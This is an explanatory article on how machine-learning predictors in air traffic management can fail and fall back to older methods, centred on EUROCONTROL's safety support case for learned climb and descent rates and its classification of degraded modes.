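# Degraded modes and fallback for machine-learning predictors in air traffic management

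## Learned predictors in air traffic management

Air traffic management keeps aircraft apart and matches the number of flights to what airports and airspace can handle. Much of this work depends on forecasts, such as how fast an aircraft will climb, when it will cross the runway threshold, or whether its crew will break off the landing. Engineers have long computed some of these forecasts from tables and formulas. More recently, researchers and service providers have trained models on records of past flights to make the same forecasts or ones that no table covers. Such a model is called a learned predictor when an air traffic function uses its output, which may be a rate, time, distance or probability. Sooner or later it will give a wrong answer, a late one or none at all, so anyone putting it into service has to work out beforehand what its users would receive in that case.

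### Who provides the services

Air traffic controllers watch the aircraft in one block of airspace, called a sector, and instruct pilots to keep the aircraft apart. Tower controllers manage the runway, approach controllers line up arrivals, and controllers in area control centres handle aircraft en route. Most work for an air navigation service provider, typically a national one, such as NATS in the United Kingdom or Austro Control in Austria.

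Air traffic management includes air traffic control, airspace management, which plans and divides the sky, and flow and capacity management, which keeps traffic within what controllers can handle. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), the handbook for Europe's flow managers, takes this definition from the International Civil Aviation Organization. In Europe, the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL runs the Network Manager, the single body that coordinates flow management for 43 states. Its rolling plan combines data from around 350 airlines, 68 area control centres and 55 airports, according to EUROCONTROL's *Optimised operational performance*. Controllers separate the aircraft, and the Network Manager supplies them and the airlines with information and departure times.

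Flight planning is one of three Network Manager services that matter here. Every flight under instrument rules that enters, leaves or crosses the participating countries files a plan with the Network Manager. *Europe*, a guidance page from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes the Network Manager's system as the sole source of those plans for air traffic control. The system computes the flight's 4D trajectory, its predicted path in three dimensions and time. EUROCONTROL's *IFPS Message Distribution to ETFMS* (2025) explains that the system uses this path to work out which control units the flight will pass through and when each unit needs its copy of the plan. Height matters because sectors often lie in layers. If the software predicts too slow a climb, the flight may appear to pass under a sector it will actually enter.

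The flow service uses the same kind of trajectory to count the flights expected in each sector and, where necessary, allocates departure slots, as EUROCONTROL's *ETFMS* sets out. In Pierre's manual, flow managers first look for more capacity, for example by splitting a busy sector between two teams, then move traffic to where there is room, and only then hold aircraft on the ground with departure slots. The Network Manager also assigns the codes that aircraft transponders send back to the radar. The controller's display uses these codes to match each position to a flight, so two aircraft in the same area should not have the same code.

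Separate systems handled flight plans and flow until EUROCONTROL merged the flight-plan functions into the flow system with the release of 4 November 2025 (EUROCONTROL, *iNM Delivery Roadmap*, 2026). Earlier documents, including the 2021 safety case discussed below, therefore describe the two as separate systems.

### Three kinds of predictor

The first candidate is the Network Manager's own and concerns the vertical part of the trajectory. The older method takes climb and descent rates from BADA, EUROCONTROL's aircraft performance database, which holds static values. An aircraft's actual rate depends on factors the Network Manager cannot know a few hours before departure, above all take-off mass, since a heavy aircraft climbs more slowly than a light one of the same type. *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021) describes a proposal to take the rates from a model trained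 on past flights instead.

Whenever EUROCONTROL's trajectory software, Curtain, builds or updates a trajectory, it requests a rate from the model and uses it to compute the climb or descent curve. The flight-planning, flow and radar-code services all use the finished trajectory. Nobody sees the rate, but staff can judge whether a finished trajectory is realistic, as they could before the change. The specification calls for up to 100 requests a second, and at that volume staff can check only a small share of the trajectories.

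Krastev does not quantify the gain in accuracy. Controllers' instructions, airline procedures, the unknown take-off mass and errors in the weather forecast all make real flights deviate from any prediction, so the requirement is only that learned climb rates should "in general" be more accurate than BADA's. The work was exploratory, and the table for evidence that each requirement had been met is empty because EUROCONTROL intended to fill it in after a decision to put the model into service. The 2026 roadmap lists two phases of work on trajectory management but has no entry for learned climb rates.

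Software that helps space landing aircraft shows its result to the controller. Each aircraft leaves turbulent air behind it, so the next one has to keep back, traditionally by a fixed distance that depends on the two aircraft types. With fixed distances, a headwind reduces the number of landings per hour. At a ground speed of 140 knots, gaps of five nautical miles let 28 aircraft an hour cross the threshold; if a headwind cuts the ground speed to 110 knots, the same gaps allow 22. Time-based separation keeps the time between aircraft constant, so the distance shrinks in a headwind. Controllers work with distances on a screen, so software has to convert the time into miles, which requires predicting how fast each aircraft will fly the last part of its approach.

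*A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, by De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, describes how EUROCONTROL trains models to predict aircraft behaviour near the runway from an airport's own traffic and weather records, using a training pipeline called COAST. The models replace more cautious allowances for that behaviour. The paper estimates that the models and a suitable display tool together increase landings at peak hours by up to 5% in light winds, and by more in strong winds.

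The controller's screen shows two marks behind the leading aircraft. The final target distance shows the separation needed at the threshold, and the initial target distance shows the wider spacing to set before the leader slows down and the gap shrinks. Cramet (2024), in *AI for the Aviation Network*, assigns the initial mark to approach controllers and the final one to both approach and tower controllers. Neither group sees the predicted flying time used to place a mark, so one that is half a mile too close looks much like a correct one.

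The third case, go-around prediction, has no older calculation to replace. In a go-around, the crew abandons the landing, climbs away and circles back for another attempt, which disrupts the plan for other aircraft about to land or take off. Controllers today react when it happens. SafeOPS, a European research project coordinated by the Technical University of Munich, built a prototype to warn them in advance. *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, reports that the team worked out difficult scenarios with tower controllers, simulated them with predictions added, and took the results back to the controllers. The controllers could accept that the model would miss some go-arounds, provided that the ones it did predict had 90% confidence.

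Controllers understandably prefer a missed go-around to a false warning, since a miss leaves them where they are now, whereas a false warning may lead them to hold back a departure unnecessarily. Keeping false warnings low enough is difficult because go-arounds are rare. Suppose three approaches in a thousand end in a go-around, and a model catches all three while raising a false alarm on just 1% of the rest. It would give three correct warnings and about ten false ones.

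As of late 2026, several large airports use spacing tools daily, but it is harder to tell how many of these tools rely on learned models. *Intelligent Approach delivers on-time boost and carbon cuts* (International Airport Review, 2025), an article from the supplier Leidos, reports that NATS has used its Intelligent Approach tool to calculate the gap for each pair of arrivals at Heathrow since December 2024. The tool also runs at Toronto Pearson, Schiphol and Gatwick. A provider can compute such gaps from either analysed or learned speed profiles, so these sites are evidence of flexible spacing but not necessarily of machine learning. Cramet presented COAST in early 2024 as a EUROCONTROL service that supplies airports with learned models. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, wrote in an undated blog post that EUROCONTROL's Maastricht control centre already uses a learned predictor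 of 4D trajectories, but the post is weak evidence on its own. The US Federal Aviation Administration has taken its SMART system nationwide (Broderick, *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide*, 2026). SMART advises traffic managers, not the controllers who separate aircraft (KUNR, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, 2026). At a EUROCONTROL meeting in November 2026, operators described moving prototypes into live use and suppliers showed predictors of delay and congestion (Corry, *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*, 2026). Other tools were still in development when their makers described them, including Singapore's countdown for the gap between departures (The Straits Times, *New AI tool to automate Singapore air traffic control*) and models of the final approach at Lisbon and Barcelona (CORDIS, *Enhancing final approach management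 with AI*).

### Failures and degraded modes

An electronic sign at a bus stop can illustrate the few terms safety engineers use for what can go wrong. The sign shows the minutes until the next bus, which a learned predictor estimates from the position of the bus and from past journeys. Aviation law uses the term "functional system" for the people, procedures and equipment that together perform a function. In this example, the functional system consists of the predictor, the sign, the radio link, the control-room staff and their instructions.

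A failure mode is a way in which one component can fail. A bus arrival predictor may return 4 minutes when the bus is 11 minutes away, return the right number after the bus has gone, or return nothing. A fallback is whatever does the predictor's job when the predictor does not. For the bus, the fallback is the printed timetable, and the sign can show its times instead. For the Network Manager, it would be BADA.

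A degraded mode is a reduced level of service, defined by what the passenger experiences. A sign showing wrong times is a degraded mode, whereas a predictor crash is only a possible cause of one. The passenger may lose nothing if the predictor crashes on a quiet Sunday and the timetable takes over, but loses all information from the sign if its power supply fails, even while the predictor works perfectly. A faulty position report and a badly trained model may also produce the same wrong number, which the person at the stop experiences as the same event. Krastev's definition covers not only equipment but also staff shortages and procedures that no longer suit an abnormal situation. If degraded modes are classified by what the passenger experiences, the learned climb rates created no new ones, only new ways of entering existing ones.

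Three measures describe how well a service performs. Integrity is the correctness of its output, so the times on a passenger sign should be complete, accurate and consistent. Availability is whether passengers can use the service when they need it, and reliability is the probability that it will run without failure for a stated period. People often confuse availability with reliability. A sign that goes blank for one second every hour is available more than 99.9% of the time, but it never runs for two hours without a failure. If a sign instead works for a year and then stays dark for a month while the operator waits for a part, it is reliable over most periods of practical interest but available only about 92% of the time.

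### Wrong numbers from working code

Suppose the bus predictor was trained on a year of journeys when the high street was open, and the council then closes the street. The program still does its arithmetic correctly, but the sign shows 6 minutes for a bus that will take 15. A programmer would find no bug in the code, because the error comes from the mismatch between the training data and today's traffic. The simplest check would catch a prediction of minus 40 minutes, but it would miss this error because 6 minutes is believable.

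Older methods also give wrong answers, and BADA's errors prompted the work on learned predictors. But an engineer can look up the value a table gives for an aircraft and trace its source, and a tester can check the program against its specification line by line. No specification states which rate a learned model should return for a particular flight, so its developers can only measure how often, and by how much, it errs on flights outside its training data. Rerunning a case does not help, because a trained model normally repeats its answer, and it is likely to make similar errors on similar flights.

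De Petris and colleagues write that the usual certification methods work for deterministic systems but not for data-driven, probabilistic ones. They instead propose an acceptable error rate, such as allowing the prediction to fall short of the true value in 2% of cases, and require that the rate hold evenly across conditions. Without that requirement, a model could meet the overall rate while failing often in some conditions. For example, if one aircraft type makes up 5% of arrivals, a model that fails on a fifth of them and on about 1% of the others still has an overall error rate of about 2%.

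The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists several of the same difficulties in its concept paper on machine learning: unfamiliar sources of uncertainty, unintended behaviour, training data that may not represent real operations, and limits on how well people can understand a complex model. Its two worked air traffic management examples are the climb and descent rates and time-based spacing. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a discussion paper from an industry forum, also warns that models may degrade as procedures, aircraft or data sources change, and that a model built for one airport may not work at another. Cramet likewise lists the need to retrain at each airport as a constraint on COAST.

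### Two legal duties

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 sets common requirements for organisations that provide air traffic management and navigation services in the European Union. When a provider changes a functional system, the type of assessment required depends on the service it provides. A provider of air traffic services, whose controllers separate aircraft, must show that the change is safe through a safety assessment, in which it identifies the hazards, estimates the risk and argues that the risk is acceptable. Other providers, such as those that supply weather data, navigation signals or flow management, must carry out a safety support assessment to show that, after the change, their service will behave only as specified, in the conditions specified.

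The split exists because a supplier can promise a level of accuracy but usually cannot judge the harm an error would cause. The Network Manager, for example, can establish that a fault would send a control centre the wrong traffic count, but the effect depends on the centre's staffing, equipment and procedures.

Krastev's document is a safety support case limited to the services themselves. The EUROCONTROL team noted measures that control centres might take to limit the effect of a failure, but gave them no credit in the assessment because they are the users' responsibility. The team concluded that the flight-planning, flow and radar-code services would continue to meet their specifications, and left each control centre to judge the safety of how it uses them.

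Controllers use the spacing tool to separate aircraft, so De Petris and colleagues leave its acceptable error rate to the service provider, which would set the rate in its local safety assessment and agree it with the regulator. They suggest comparing it with how often aircraft at that airport already land closer together than they should.

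## From a failed prediction to a degraded mode

EUROCONTROL's safety support case had to show that the Network Manager's services would still behave as specified once the trajectory software used machine-learned climb and descent rates. Krastev and five colleagues did the analysis in sessions between November 2020 and January 2021. They defined the scope of the change, traced how software failures would affect what users receive, looked for the causes of those failures, checked how the system should behave when nothing fails, and wrote requirements. EUROCONTROL also intended the case, dated 3 February 2021, as input to the machine-learning guidance that EASA was drafting, and EASA's concept paper reprints much of the case.

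The software change is small, adding one module, the learned predictor, and modifying one program, Curtain. The predictor would run on the same virtual machines as the flight-planning and flow systems, so EUROCONTROL needed no new hardware, and staff would keep their existing procedures. But the change would have a wide effect, because the Network Manager computes a trajectory when an airline files a plan, changes it or reports a delay, when radar shows a flight off its computed path, and often when staff simulate a flow measure. EASA roughly estimates 300 million trajectories on a day with 30,000 flights, or about 10,000 per flight.

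### Sorting failures by the number of flights

In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure to its effect on what users receive. Here the users are airlines, control centres and flow managers, who receive flight plan messages, traffic counts, departure slots and radar codes. A failure matters if it makes one of those outputs missing, wrong or late. The team considered only failures that it found credible and that related to the change, because the Network Manager's baseline safety support case already covers the existing services. The team then matched each failure to the baseline's numbered list of degraded modes.

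In Krastev's classification, one or a few wrong trajectories are a loss of integrity, while several, many or all are a loss of availability. A service that is running but sending out wrong data can count as unavailable because the document defines availability as the probability that the service behaves as specified. A flow service that miscounts half the traffic does not behave as specified, even if every screen is working.

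Krastev gives no number for the boundary between "few" and "several". The monitoring chapter comes closest by tying interruptions to an error-rate threshold for trajectory calculation, but it gives no value for the threshold.

The table shows the six degraded modes that the team linked to the change. The failure cases are numbered 01 to 10, and a number in brackets marks a variant of a case.

| Service | Type of loss | Degraded mode | Failure cases |
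|---|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | Integrity | DGM10: incorrect or partial flight plan data | 01, 02(1), 04(2), 05, 07, 08, 09, 10 |
| Flight planning | Availability | DGM06: total interruption | 02(2), 03, 08 |
| Flow management | Integrity | DGM15: incorrect demand data, balancing of demand and capacity, or helpdesk support | 02(1), 08, 10 |
| Flow management | Availability | DGM11: total interruption | 02(2), 03, 08 |
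| Radar codes | Integrity | DGM19: incorrect code assignment | 02(1), 08, 10 |
| Radar codes | Availability | DGM17: total interruption | 02(2), 03, 08 |

The main text lists these cases only by number, and an embedded spreadsheet describes them in detail. Case 08 is in every row, so its effects can range from spoiling a single flight plan to stopping all three services. Case 02 looks like one failure at two scales, since its first variant is in the integrity rows and its second is in the availability rows.

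Five of the cases (01, 04(2), 05, 07 and 09) damage only flight plan data. This is harder to explain, because the flow and radar-code services rely on trajectories from the same program. It is possibly because a single bad trajectory sends a plan to the wrong control units, whereas an error of one flight in an hourly count of forty seldom changes a decision.

The list also has no mode between a few wrong trajectories and a total interruption. If the predictor failed for all departures from one airport for an hour, the rule would class that as a loss of availability, but the only availability modes listed are total interruptions.

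### Why the team found no new degraded mode

The team found no new degraded mode, and its definitions made finding one very unlikely. The baseline defines modes by a service's output, and its list already included wrong output and no output for each of the three services. Only a new kind of output would create a new mode. For example, if the Network Manager began sending control centres a confidence value with each trajectory, that value could be wrong, and the list would need another entry.

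This approach saves a lot of work because the service specifications don't change, and neither do the baseline's assumptions about what users do when a service degrades. The baseline's analysis of causes also stays valid. That analysis is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a degraded mode back to the basic events that could cause it. The tree goes no deeper than large processes such as the Profiler, which computes trajectories, and the predictor is inside the Profiler. The team concluded that EUROCONTROL would only have to add ten permanent requirements to the baseline's list.

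The fault tree looks the same before and after the change, although the Profiler now has more ways to fail. The finding of "no new degraded mode" covers only the kinds of failure. The main text gives no frequency for any mode, with or without the predictor, so it doesn't show whether users would see wrong data or interruptions more often than they do now.

### One wrong rate, followed through three services

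The numbers in this example are invented. A flight climbs through 10,000 feet at 10:00 on its way to 35,000 feet, covering seven nautical miles a minute over the ground. It is in a sector called Low, which reaches 28,500 feet. The sector above, called High, belongs to a different control centre. Both sectors end 100 miles further along the route.

The aircraft will in fact climb at 1,850 feet a minute, entering High at 10:10 and leaving it at about 10:14. If the predictor returns 1,500 instead, the computed entry time moves to 10:12. The flight still counts towards High in the same hour, so probably nobody notices the error.

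Now suppose it returns 1,000 feet a minute. The flight would need 18.5 minutes to reach 28,500 feet, and by then it would be well past the end of both sectors. The computed path leaves Low at about 24,300 feet and never enters High. The same happens at any predicted rate below about 1,295 feet a minute. The effect on the services therefore depends on where the sector boundaries are as well as on the size of the error.

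The centre that controls High is no longer on the computed path, so the flight-planning service does not send it the plan. Its controllers will see an aircraft climbing towards them but have no data on it unless the centre below passes the data on (DGM10). The flow service counts 40 flights entering High between 10:00 and 11:00, when 41 are coming. If High can take 40 an hour, flow managers see a sector that is full but not overloaded, and take no action (DGM15).

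The failed prediction may also lead to a conflict between radar codes. A code has four digits from 0 to 7, which allows only 4,096 combinations, so the Network Manager has to reuse codes and needs the trajectories to keep flights with the same code apart. If the flight is wrongly predicted to stay out of High, the service could give its code to another aircraft that will be in High at 10:12, and a controller's display could then confuse the two (DGM19). Unlike the error in the count, this requires a coincidence.

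EUROCONTROL's Maastricht control centre took up machine learning to predict trajectories because it wanted better predictions of sector occupancy, which depend on trajectories. Belkoura (2021), in *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System*, describes the aim as bringing flight plans closer to flown trajectories up to six hours before a flight enters the centre's airspace.

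### A small error in every flight

The classification rule has trouble with a different fault in the same invented airspace, in which the predictor returns climb rates 5% too low for every flight. The example flight is now predicted to enter High about half a minute late, an error nobody checking its trajectory would object to. But flights that really climb at between 1,295 and 1,363 feet a minute have predicted rates below the break, so they are missing from High's count. If three flights an hour climb at such rates, flow managers see 39 entries every hour when 42 are coming. Random errors of the same size would do much less harm, because some flights that stay below High would be wrongly counted and would partly offset the missing ones.

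The rule does not classify this fault well. Because the fault affects every trajectory, the rule would class it as a loss of availability, yet no service stops. Users receive a slightly wrong count, which is a loss of integrity. Counting flights works well for faults that make a trajectory plainly wrong, but it ignores how large the errors are and whether they are all in the same direction.

BADA also has biases. Gheorghe (2024), in *Prediction of Aircraft Take-off Weight using Machine Learning*, a master's thesis from a traineeship at EUROCONTROL, explains that the flight-planning and flow systems use BADA's simpler tables, which don't account for aircraft mass. A learned predictor may well have smaller biases. The team also required an evaluation with real flight plan data before operation, which should expose a bias present from the start. A bias that develops later, as airlines change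 their fleets or procedures, is harder to catch, because the integrity criterion is based on the number of reported incidents and few people would report a count that is off by three.

### When the whole process stops

The software keeps running after a wrong prediction, but a crash inside the predictor may stop it because of how EUROCONTROL built the predictor into the flow system. According to EASA, the Profiler contains Curtain, which calls the predictor as a library in the same process and memory. The developers chose this design because the delay of a network call to a separate server would have made the predictions useless.

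EASA's estimate of 300 million trajectories a day comes to about 3,500 a second on average, but the predictor only has to handle up to 100 requests a second. If each trajectory needs one request, either at least 35 copies of the predictor share the work or the estimate is much too high.

Suppose a flight plan contains a value that makes the library write outside its own memory, a familiar kind of software fault. The operating system ends the whole process, which also stops Curtain and the older BADA calculation. According to EASA's description, the flow system fails if one Profiler fails, even though several run side by side and a fixed formula assigns each flight to one of them. Flow managers then lose their traffic counts and the means to allocate slots (DGM11).

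The flight-planning system also uses Curtain, so the same plan could crash it (DGM06), and radar-code assignment depends on the same trajectories (DGM17). A restart may not help, because if the new process picks up the same flight with the same data, it will crash again until someone removes the flight or turns off the predictor.

The team reviewed the baseline's list of common-cause failures, events that disable a component together with its backup, and found that the change did not affect it. This is defensible to a point, since a crash in Curtain could already stop everything before the change. But the predictor adds a large new library to the Curtain process, and the fallback runs in that same process.

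### Requirement R-01

To find causes, the team held guided brainstorming sessions in which technical staff went through every failure case and suggested what in the new or modified software might cause it. Technical and safety staff then reviewed the results. Brainstorming suits a design that has no failure records, but its results depend on who takes part. The six participants were a safety expert, an air traffic management expert and four people who lead or design software work. Together, the sessions and the failure analysis produced thirteen requirements. The check of normal behaviour added five more, including ones on the interface to Curtain and the predictor's performance on flights outside its training data.

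The central requirement, R-01, is that Curtain must have another way of calculating the rate, for example from a BADA table. The team linked R-01 to all six degraded modes and none of the other requirements to more than three.

The wide coverage makes sense because the same fallback works for one flight or for all of them. If Curtain rejects the rate for one flight, the older method supplies a usable one, and the flight's plan, count and code are what they would have been before the change. If the predictor returns no rates at all, Curtain can compute every climb and descent with the older method, and the services keep running. Without R-01, Curtain could not finish any trajectory during such an outage, and all three services would stop.

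It does not cover every cause of those six modes. It helps against wrong rates only if something recognises that the rate is wrong, and the team wrote separate requirements for such checks. In the example above, Curtain would have had to reject 1,000 feet a minute, which is a believable rate. R-01 does nothing if the whole process crashes, because the older calculation stops too. Protection against such a crash has to come from testing the software beforehand and monitoring memory and processor load in operation.

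The predictor and its fallback are also less separate than the wording of R-01 suggests. One of the ten inputs EASA lists for the trained model is the climb rate in the trajectory that the flow system has already computed from the flight plan, and that rate comes from BADA. EUROCONTROL scrambled the values of each candidate input and measured how much worse the predictions became. For climbs, the BADA-based rate mattered second most, after the height band. So the model partly corrects the older method instead of replacing it. For R-01 this dependence is harmless, because BADA needs nothing from the learned model. But a wrong entry in the BADA tables would cause errors in both the learned rate and the fallback.

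### What is lost on fallback

When Curtain falls back on BADA, the services lose whatever accuracy the learned predictor had added. EUROCONTROL measured the added accuracy by replaying past days of traffic through its own systems, once with the existing software and once with the learned predictor. EASA gives the results for three days of 2020 without a unit. According to Gheorghe, who had the project's internal draft report, the measure is the deviation between the computed and the flown trajectory, in flight levels (steps of 100 feet).

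| Day in 2020 | Average deviation with BADA | Average deviation with learned rates | Gain from learned rates | Increase in deviation on fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 544,428 | 514,225 | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 August | 283,051 | 265,889 | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| 18 December | 285,194 | 272,071 | 4.6% | 4.8% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures and is slightly larger than the gain because it is relative to the smaller deviation. The absolute values cannot refer to single flights, since 283,051 flight levels would be 28 million feet. They must be totals over many flights or points, but neither EASA nor Gheorghe states how many, so only the percentages are useful. The largest deviations shrank by 8.5% to 11%, more than the averages did.

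EUROCONTROL chose two of the days for their temperatures, which affect the altitude an aircraft's instruments show and so should make any improvement or deterioration easier to see. 14 February was cold, and also the busiest day of the year before the pandemic cut traffic; 10 August was hot. Both days fall within the period covered by the training data, January 2018 to the end of September 2020. EUROCONTROL set aside a random 5% of the data for testing and a fifth of the rest for validation, so about three quarters of the records from those two days probably went into training the model. Only 18 December lies outside the training period, and it shows the smallest gain, 4.6%. One day is little evidence, but that figure is a better guide than the other two to what a live system would gain, and to what it would lose on fallback.

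A loss of that size returns users to the accuracy they had before the change, so they might hardly notice it at first. The loss could matter more if flow managers got used to the better trajectories and began to plan closer to the limits of their sectors, because their plans would then rely on more accuracy than the older method provides. The learned rate may also make a much bigger difference for some flights than it does on average.

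### What became of the predictor

The case is still a draft, with no evidence yet that the software meets the requirements. Development had moved beyond the stage described in the 2021 document by the time EASA reprinted the case. EUROCONTROL had adapted Curtain, delivered the prediction library to the flow system and run the replays. It had not yet investigated the model's robustness, such as its response to an airport or aircraft type absent from the training data. In that situation, according to EASA's text, the older calculation would keep the service running at lower performance.

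EASA also writes that the flow system used the saved models in its "operational context", which could be misread as live service. According to Gheorghe, however, EUROCONTROL suspended the project because other work had higher priority, the full report remained an internal draft, and in 2024 the flight-planning and flow systems did not use machine learning to predict trajectories. Cramet, who manages the laboratory behind the predictor and took part in the 2021 sessions, showed three projects in detail in February 2024: COAST; ISOBAR, a flow-management predictor that uses weather and demand data; and speech recognition for radio calls.

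The software around the predictor is also changing. The flagship project in EUROCONTROL's strategy, *Trajectory 2030* (2025), is a programme to digitalise the organisation's core services. EUROCONTROL's roadmap (2026) includes a new digital platform and preparatory work on the flight-planning system. The 2021 analysis covers a predictor running inside the software of that time, so anyone reviving the predictor would first have to check that the analysis still applies.

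Gheorghe's thesis describes another attempt to improve the trajectories. A physical model calculated the climb, and machine learning predicted one of the model's missing inputs, the take-off weight, from flight plans and airport weather forecasts. On test flights at Amsterdam Schiphol, the predicted weight was off by 2.2% on average. Better weights alone did not make the trajectories more accurate, and Gheorghe recommends next studying the speeds that crews fly during the climb.

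## The assumptions behind the classification

EUROCONTROL's classification depends on assumptions that the team could not demonstrate in early 2021. Krastev records three, links each to the degraded modes it affects, and gives a short reason for believing it.

| Assumption | Condition taken as true | Degraded modes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-01 | If computing resources run out, Curtain and other processes will suffer as well as the predictor | DGM06, DGM11, DGM17 (total interruption of flight planning, flow management or radar codes) | All of them use the same disk, memory and processors |
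| A-02 | By design, the predictor cannot return wrong rates for consecutive flights | DGM10, DGM19 (incorrect flight plan data or radar codes) | Testing before release will reveal such errors, and the developers will then improve the model |
| A-03 | Curtain cannot fail to compute an alternative rate for all flights | DGM10, DGM19 | The older function has worked in operation for years |

A-01 is pessimistic, so if it is false, a fault in the predictor would do less damage than the team expected. A-02 and A-03 are optimistic, and if either is false, users are worse off than the analysis implies. These two need stronger evidence, but only A-01 has a reason that anyone can check against the system's design.

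### Thirty scattered errors or six hundred together

The team's rule depends on how many trajectories are affected, so wrong rates stay in the integrity class only if they affect few flights at a time, as assumed in A-02.

Suppose the predictor gets one flight in 1,000 badly wrong, and errors are independent from flight to flight. On a day with 30,000 flights, about 30 will have a bad trajectory, slightly more than one an hour across the whole network. A sector that handles 40 flights an hour will receive one roughly every 25 hours, and three in the same hour about once in twelve years. Each bad trajectory produces a misdirected flight plan or a count that is off by one, which is the kind of effect the integrity class describes.

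Now suppose that airlines bring in a new aircraft type that makes up 2% of traffic, or 600 flights a day, and that the predictor gets it wrong every time. Airlines base a type at particular airports, so near one of them it might make up a tenth of the traffic. The sector with 40 flights an hour would then have four wrong trajectories in a typical hour, probably all wrong in the same direction. The rule classes this as a loss of availability, although the fault in each flight is the same as before. A-02 keeps the fault in the integrity class by ruling out errors on these 600 flights a day.

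If the team dropped A-02, its requirements would not fit the new class well. The three requirements that address only availability (R-09, R-11 and R-12) concern response time and computing load, which a wrong rate that arrives on time does not affect. Checks on the rate itself would still apply to each flight, but if a wrong value looks believable for one flight of the new type, it will look believable for all 600.

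Read literally, A-02 is false even for scattered errors. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the predictor will be wrong on two flights in a row about once a month by chance. The team presumably meant a run of errors with a common cause.

Oddly, Krastev does not link A-02 to DGM15, incorrect demand data. A run of wrong flight plans causes separate problems for separate control centres, but errors in the same direction add up in a traffic count, so the flow service would be worst affected if A-02 is false.

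### What testing could reveal

Krastev writes "by design", but the reason given for A-02 is testing. The design does offer some support. The network described in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* computes each rate from ten values from one flight, so a mistake on one flight cannot carry over to the next. But this only rules out errors that spread from flight to flight, and the new aircraft type can cause errors without such spread.

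The reason also covers only runs of errors "due to AI design issues". If an airline tells its crews to climb at a different speed, the predictor may give the wrong climb rate for all its flights from that day on, although the change is not a design issue. Tests run before release cannot include later changes like this one.

Tests reveal even design issues only if they contain the kind of flight on which the model fails. EUROCONTROL drew its test data at random from the same period as its training data, so the two sets have the same aircraft types, airports and procedures in nearly the same proportions. Such a test set can show how well the model does on other flights from that period, but it has almost no chance of containing an aircraft type that the training set lacks.

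The test may also have been easier than it looks. The data set has about 370 million samples, each covering one height band of one flight, or a dozen or more per flight. EASA's wording suggests that the team picked individual samples for the test rather than whole flights. If so, nearly every test sample came from a flight whose other height bands were in the training data, with the same aircraft, weather and take-off weight. The test would then underestimate the model's error on flights it had never seen.

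EUROCONTROL also removed some flights before training. It excluded "yo-yo flights", for example, which climb and descend more than once, because they harmed the quality of the model. The team cleaned the data before splitting it, so the test set contained no such flights either. If many airlines planned these profiles on the same afternoon, for instance to stay below a congested sector, the predictor would have to handle many flights of a kind it was never tested on.

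The replays of whole days of traffic could have caught some of this, but EASA reports only average and maximum deviations. On the one replayed day outside the training period, the average deviation fell by 4.6%. It would have fallen by the same amount if the learned rates had doubled the deviation for 2% of flights and cut it by 6.7% for the rest. Results for each aircraft type, airline and airport would show whether something like this happened, but EASA does not give them.

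The most important check for A-02 is how the model responds to an unknown airport or aircraft type, which EASA says "remains to be investigated". In the published record, A-02 therefore depends on tests that the team still had to carry out.

### What many flights have in common

Past flight data cover aircraft types unevenly. *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas, 2026) studies climbs in UK airspace above 15,000 feet, using data from 60 days between May 2019 and April 2020. The data include 30,182 trajectories for the Boeing 737-800 and 318 for the Beechcraft King Air 200, a small turboprop. A random 5% test set would contain about 1,500 trajectories of the first and 16 of the second. The three rarest of the ten types make up 1.3% of the data, so a model could be badly wrong on all three and still have good overall figures.

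A new aircraft type has no flights in the data, so the result depends on how the software treats an unknown value. Hodgkin and colleagues put rare airlines and departure airports under one label, "other". This gives the model a known value to use, but flights that share the label may also share its errors. EUROCONTROL's library has a setting that replaces an invalid input with an acceptable one. If its engineers applied that setting to an unknown aircraft type, every flight of that type would get a rate meant for another aircraft.

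Weather can have the same effect on far more flights. EUROCONTROL prepared wind data while developing the model, but the final ten inputs include neither wind nor temperature. The closest input is the day of the year, which can only represent typical weather for the season. On an unusually hot day, when engines produce less thrust, the model would tend to predict too fast a climb for most flights in the region. Hodgkin and colleagues found that adding context such as the weather and the airline improved their probabilistic model by 20% across six measures. That figure does not isolate the weather, but it shows how much worse a model can perform without such inputs. They also note that controllers often climb aircraft in steps when airspace is busy. Aircraft in a crowded sector will then climb more slowly than usual at the same time, when flow managers most need a correct count.

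Data drift is a change in the mix of cases, as with a new aircraft type. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, as with a new climb procedure. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021), an early study of the problem in aviation, compared ways of handling drift in models that predict late flights. It reported that drift harmed the predictions whether it occurred often or rarely.

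The pandemic was an extreme case of drift. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports interviews with practitioners about machine learning in general, not air traffic, but they describe a problem that any predictor trained on past flights would share. One interviewee knew that the data had changed but had too little new data to train on, and so could only wait. EUROCONTROL's training data cover two years of ordinary traffic and then the first months of the pandemic. Aircraft that fly half empty are lighter and climb faster, so the resulting prediction errors would affect nearly all flights at once, in the same direction.

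A predictor trained on past traffic can become outdated when a procedure changes. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun et al., 2026) trained a model on 1.15 million pieces of past trajectories around San Francisco, without charts or route names. The trajectories it generates reproduce the shape of a published departure route from the airport, but the model learned that route only from the aircraft that flew it. If the airport replaced the route tomorrow, the model would presumably keep generating the old one until someone retrained it.

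Faulty input data can also affect many flights at once. Petit and colleagues used trajectories from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position, usually from satellite navigation. Someone on the ground can jam the satellite signals or replace them with false ones (spoofing), and every aircraft in the affected area may then report a false position at the same time. According to *Towards Simple Machine Learning Baselines for GNSS RFI Detection* (2025), the interference often reaches far beyond the intended region. It appears in the broadcast data as sudden inconsistencies in the reported positions, and *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) proposes a way to find such events from the tracks.

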